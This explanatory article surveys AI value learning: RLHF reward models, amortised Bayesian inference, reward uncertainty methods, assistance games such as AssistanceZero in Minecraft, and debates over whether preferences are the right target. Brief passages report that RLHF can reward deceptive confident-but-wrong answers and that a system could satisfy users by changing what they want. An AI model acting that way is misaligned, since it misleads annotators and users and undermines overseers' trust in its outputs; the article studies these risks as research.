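Developers of today's AI assistants mostly train neural networks on people's judgements instead of writing programs that model people. The networks learn to produce what those people seem to want. This training still relies on a very simple model of people, and researchers have tried several ways of bringing it closer to inverse planning.

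### What does a reward model assume about people?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses from a language model. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses the annotators prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF and its variants, applied after a model is pretrained and then trained on example responses, as the dominant way to make general AI assistants. Laboratories may since have changed how much they rely on it.

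Reward models usually assume that an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is also the Boltzmann formula for a person with only two options, with the reward of a whole response in place of Q. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses it for comparisons and the ordinary Boltzmann formula for demonstrations. If β is 1 and A is worth 2 units more than B, the annotator picks A with probability 0.88, the same as the walker's probability of choosing a step towards the café.

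Training adjusts the network's weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, so it inverts a model of a person. It normally produces a single setting of the weights, not a posterior. The human model has a fixed structure, which assumes that every annotator compares two rewards and makes random mistakes. Each hypothesis is a setting of all the network's weights, and there may be billions of weights. Nobody can list these settings or read one as a theory of a person, as one can with "goal = café, type = short-sighted, k = 4".

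Suppose annotators can't check a difficult answer, and 70% of the time they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The model has no variable for what an annotator knows, so it learns to score the wrong answer 0.85 units higher. Collecting more comparisons only makes that figure more precise. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that RLHF can reward deceptive behaviour in this way.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers also tend to pool comparisons from many people. If 60% of annotators always pick a brief answer and 40% always pick a long one, the reward model learns to score the brief answer 0.41 units higher, a weak preference that none of the annotators has.

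### Cost, coverage and correctness

Saying that a value learning method "scales" can mean that it runs fast enough on large problems, that it can represent the right hypothesis among far too many to list, or that it infers what people really want. A method can have some of these properties without the others. RLHF is efficient enough to train large language models, and its networks can represent a huge variety of reward functions. But it accounts for only a narrow range of human errors, and neither efficiency nor expressiveness makes the inferred rewards correct. Correctness is also the hardest of the three to test, because the experimenter has to know what the person wanted.

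### Training a network to output the posterior

A network can learn to do Bayesian inference by training on simulated people. The developer draws a hypothesis about a person from the prior, runs the human model to simulate that person's behaviour, and trains the network to recover the hypothesis from the behaviour. Of the simulated walkers who take two steps towards the café, 98% want the café. If training rewards accurate probabilities, the network will therefore learn to output 0.98 for these walkers, which is the probability Bayes' rule gives.

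This is called amortised inference because the developer runs the computationally intensive simulations once and spreads that computation over every later use. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) explains that the trained network can then produce posterior samples for any dataset compatible with the model. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* trains its network on exact posteriors. A single pass through the network then replaces a new Bayesian calculation for each environment the observer considers.

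In principle, a network can handle programs with varying structure. If the simulated walkers come from both branches of the walker program, the network can learn to output the weight of each branch as well as the probability of each goal.

The network reduces the computation needed for inference, but the goals it can recognise still depend on the program that generated its training examples. If no simulated walker had the library as a goal, the network has not been trained to recognise one who does. The sampler that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used could correct for a poor network's guesses, but a network that outputs the posterior directly can pass its mistakes into the answer unless the developer adds a correction.

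### Keeping track of uncertainty about rewards

A common way to add uncertainty to a reward model is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting weights and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Disagreement can reveal that the networks have seen too little of some kinds of data. It is much less useful for detecting a wrong model of human behavior, because all the networks share that model. For example, five reward models trained on the daily smoker's choices would probably all assign high reward to smoking.

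Bajgar and colleagues' method, QVIRL, approximates the whole posterior. They tested it on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. They compared it with ValueWalk, a slow sampling method that served as the reference, and AVRIL, an earlier neural method. A 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. Policy scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the best possible policy.

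| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

QVIRL's uncertainty was also useful for choosing where to ask for another demonstration. On the grids, QVIRL learned from its chosen questions nearly as well as ValueWalk did, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten questions.

This is good evidence that a fast approximation can be well calibrated when its model of the human is right. The simulated experts were Boltzmann-rational, as the method assumed. On two Atari games, QVIRL performed about as well as a strong method that keeps no posterior over rewards, but there was no reference posterior for checking QVIRL's intervals.

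Baur and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence about one reward function R:

P(R | feedback) ∝ P(R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(comparisons | R) × P(ratings | R) × P(stops | R)

Each factor is a small model of human behavior. For example, if a supervisor has not yet stopped a robot, the probability that they stop it at a given moment is 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated loss), where the loss is how much worse the robot's actions have been than the best ones. If λ is 0.1, the probability is 39% at a loss of 5 and 86% at a loss of 20.

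A simpler approach is to train one reward model on each kind of feedback and average them. But the models may use different scales, and one whose outputs are ten times larger will dominate the average. In three grid worlds and Lunar Lander, the averaged models scored 94, 55, 47 and 60, on a scale where 100 is about the best possible. With all four kinds of feedback, MAVRL scored 100, 100, 95 and 94. It also took about five seconds to train on a grid, compared with more than two and a half minutes for MCMC.

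The researchers then made the simulated people behave differently from what the model assumed. When this mismatch affected the comparisons, ratings or stops in two of the grids, MAVRL kept at least 90% of its performance because the other evidence made up for the error. When the demonstrators were noisier than assumed, its scores fell from 100 to 38 and 50. Extra kinds of evidence therefore protect against some incorrect assumptions about human behavior but not others. All the feedback was simulated, so none of it contained the systematic biases of real annotators.

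### Putting a planning budget inside a learned model

A neural network can also supply part of a human model whose other parts remain readable. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer how long each person thinks ahead. If b is the number of rounds of planning, then

P(action | state) = Σ_b P(b | person) × P(action | state, R, b)

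Computing the sum would be slow if every budget needed its own search. The method therefore uses "anytime" algorithms, which can stop after any round and still return an answer. One 20-round search gives an answer for every budget from 1 to 20 rounds, whereas separate searches would take 210 rounds in total.

In a test on simulated mazes, five agents with planning budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 headed for exits with unknown rewards. The model predicted 44% of their actions in new states, while a Boltzmann model predicted 20%. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, whereas the Boltzmann model's β hardly differed between agents. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to wrong estimates of the rewards, though the agents also chose partly at random. The researchers had generated the behaviour with the same planner that the model assumed, so having the right planner was evidently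 not enough to infer the rewards correctly.

The advantage was much smaller with real people. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it from three, the model fitted by players' skill identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the Boltzmann version. When fitted by difficulty, the model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version.

A neural network trained on about six million chess moves suggested likely moves and evaluated positions, and a search of adjustable length used its suggestions. This combination predicted 44.2% of players' moves, compared with 43.8% for the best earlier approach and 42.1% for imitation without search. The inferred search lengths rose with players' ratings and with the time allowed, as one would expect. But the model assumed that everyone wanted to win, so the experiment tested whether an observer can learn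 how people plan and did not test whether it can learn what they want.

### Assistance games

The methods above infer a reward function and leave another system to act on it. An assistance game combines the two tasks. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Researchers introduced the idea in 2014 and 2016, under names including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

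Unlike CLIPS, which never asks questions, an assistant that plays an assistance game well will ask when doing so raises its expected score. Suppose it gains 10 points for doing the right task and loses 10 for doing the wrong one, and it gives the likelier of two tasks a probability of 0.6. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If asking a question loses 1 point and the answer reveals the right task, asking first has an expected value of 9. At a probability of 0.97, acting at once has an expected value of 9.4, so the assistant should act without asking. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages such questions because annotators usually rate a single response. They add that an assistance game removes the incentive to fool the annotator, since the assistant's success depends on the person's true reward function.

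These games are hard to solve, and earlier experiments had at most about 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built such a game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each incorrect block.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing. An assistant that guesses blocks correctly 20% of the time loses an average of 0.6 points per block, so early in training it scores higher by standing still. Even after careful tuning, the assistant trained with PPO built only 7% of the house.

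AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from choosing actions. One part of its neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location, another predicts the person's next action, and a tree search uses both predictions to plan. If the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to stone belonging at a location, placing stone there gains 0.6 points on average. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's block actions from about 200 to 158.

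The network gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers in total, rather than a list of possible houses. These probabilities are enough here because each block counts separately towards the reward. But they can't distinguish a house that is either all stone or all wood from one that mixes the two at random. Many things people want have parts that matter only in combination, so they would need a richer representation.

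### Which model of the builder worked best?

To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated person who knew the blueprint and built as people do. They recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared several kinds of human model by their prediction error.

| Human model | Prediction error | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
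| Planner that aims for the best result | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that assumed people were nearly rational predicted them worst, and the assistants trained with those models also performed worst. The pure imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The model that combined planning with imitation searched for useful moves while favouring those a recorded player might make, and it generally produced the best assistants.

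In the final test, 16 people each built the same house several times, alone and with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for a network trained to imitate such a helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. When a participant removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero often removed the rest of the extra blocks.

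This is the best evidence here that neural networks can handle an enormous set of goals and still help real people. The comparison with standard training is weaker, because the researchers didn't test full RLHF and had few recordings of a human helper to imitate. The test houses were new but came from the same collection as the training houses. Participants were copying a blueprint, so there was a right answer to check against. Like the gem puzzles, the experiment shows correct inference of an assigned goal, but on a far larger scale.

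### Could a language model learn this way?

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to turn conversation into an assistance game. Messages would be the actions, and a description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another, which could see the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

Three papers from 2026 take a similar approach. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, a language model summarises what people wanted in real conversations, and a simulated user pursues that goal with an assistant that sees only the messages. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* gives the simulated user a private assessment of each reply, which can be used as the reward. Every version of the training improved a small assistant with 1.5 billion parameters. *Learning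 to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* uses simulated users to teach an assistant to clarify vague requests. It also emphasises testing on real people, and notes that a related project tested its assistants on only five.

The simulated user now serves as the model of the human, and it can be wrong. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that language models trained as assistants play users who are too cooperative and direct, which makes the assistant's job easier than it would be with real people. An assistant trained with such users could learn to expect everyone to state clearly what they want. The hidden goals may also be wrong. If the summary of a conversation leaves out what the person cared about, the judge will reward the assistant for missing it too.

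*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) also advances the theory. It studies a game played over many rounds. In each round, the person has one of N preferences and takes an action, and the assistant responds after seeing only that action. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, the game has about 30 billion pairs of strategies. The paper's algorithms avoid searching through them all. Over many rounds, the players' average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would achieve. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

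This is the first proof that players can efficiently learn to play such games well, but it has limited relevance to ordinary users. The computing time grows with the number of preferences, so the method would be infeasible for 10⁴⁰⁰ separate houses. The proof also assumes that the person follows a prescribed learning algorithm and that the assistant learns the true reward after every round.

### Do people's values have a structure to learn?

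The Minecraft assistant had to learn only enough about a person's wishes to help with one task, which researchers call narrow value learning. Ambitious value learning aims to learn what a person cares about in general, well enough for an AI to act on it in situations the person has never faced.

Behaviour covers only a small part of what people care about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never had occasion to show this, yet anyone can infer it from their wish to stay healthy. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI could do the same, because people value many things as means to others. The proposed value of an outcome o is

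V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum runs over the outcomes x that o affects. When the choice is between x happening and not happening, the impact simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam values avoiding the flu at 100 units and thinks a vaccine raises her chance of avoiding it from 90% to 96%. The impact is 6, and if she minds the injection by 1 unit, vaccination is worth 5 to her. An AI that knows this can predict that a painless nasal spray, which she believes would raise the chance to 98%, would be worth 8. An AI that knew only that she likes vaccination couldn't predict this, and might keep recommending the vaccine in a year when it didn't work.

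De Font-Reaulx contrasts this with statistical prediction, which works for recommending music but needs precedents that new technologies and catastrophes lack. This contrast may be weaker for language models, since a network trained on text about illness and scorpions could learn the same relations between means and ends. The larger difficulty is that the formula starts from things people value for their own sake, which an observer still has to learn from ambiguous behaviour. The formula also doesn't determine which values an AI should act on. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they wrongly believe it is harmless.

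### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues agree that a reward function leaves out people's reasons, but they conclude that there may be no complete ranking of preferences for an AI to discover, however good its inference. In their view, people construct preferences from their values as they make decisions, and both can change. Someone may find two careers impossible to compare, or come to love an art form by deciding to practise it.

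They accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against price. They propose aligning general assistants with standards suited to their role, such as the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would still learn about its user, but would respect the user's autonomy and help with hard choices without pretending to know the best option. It might also refuse to harm other people, even if its user wanted it to.

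They argue that RLHF already works partly like this. Annotators typically judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, which tells us how they think an assistant should behave rather than what they want from life. A reward model trained on these judgements therefore estimates a standard for one role, and shouldn't be seen as a failed attempt at ambitious value learning. There is little reason to expect it to reveal what any annotator values elsewhere.

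*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences can form through interaction with the AI. If the only test is whether users get what they say they want, a system could pass by changing what they want. Using a better posterior over their current preferences wouldn't reveal the change.

Role-based standards make some decisions easier. An assistant could offer to help the smoker quit, and accept a refusal, without first working out which desire is the real one. But people disagree about these standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say society would have to settle them collectively. Developers would also need evidence of what the standards require in a given case. If that evidence comes from annotators' judgements, a model that mistakes confident answers for truthful ones will get the standard wrong too.

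### Does the human model need to be readable?

One argument for general learned systems is that nobody can write down everything that affects human behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that any list of known biases is limited by current psychology. In the Minecraft experiments, a network trained on 18 sessions predicted people's behaviour far better than the models based on rationality, even though no programmer had told it what mistakes players make. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a network with memory can also represent a mixture of people with different skills, which is part of what programs with varying structure provide.

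But a system can predict people well without having identified what they want, as Shah and colleagues' experiment with learned planners showed. The Minecraft researchers avoided this problem because their network was given the blueprint when it learned how people build. That approach isn't available for a smoker's values, because no one can supply a correct description of them for training.

A developer can read an explicit model and so correct it, for example by adding a branch for temptation and checking whether the model still infers that a smoker wants to smoke. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that without a formal theory of how to reason about values, the only general way to check an AI's reasoning is to compare it with fallible human judgement. They suggest using structured models of humans to estimate a user's goals, but acknowledge that such models may turn out to be unnecessary.

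AssistanceZero lies between the two approaches. It learned from data, but it did much better than PPO because the researchers gave it separate parts for the goal and the plan. A developer could show the player the house it predicts and ask whether the prediction is right, even though nobody can tell how the network arrived at it.
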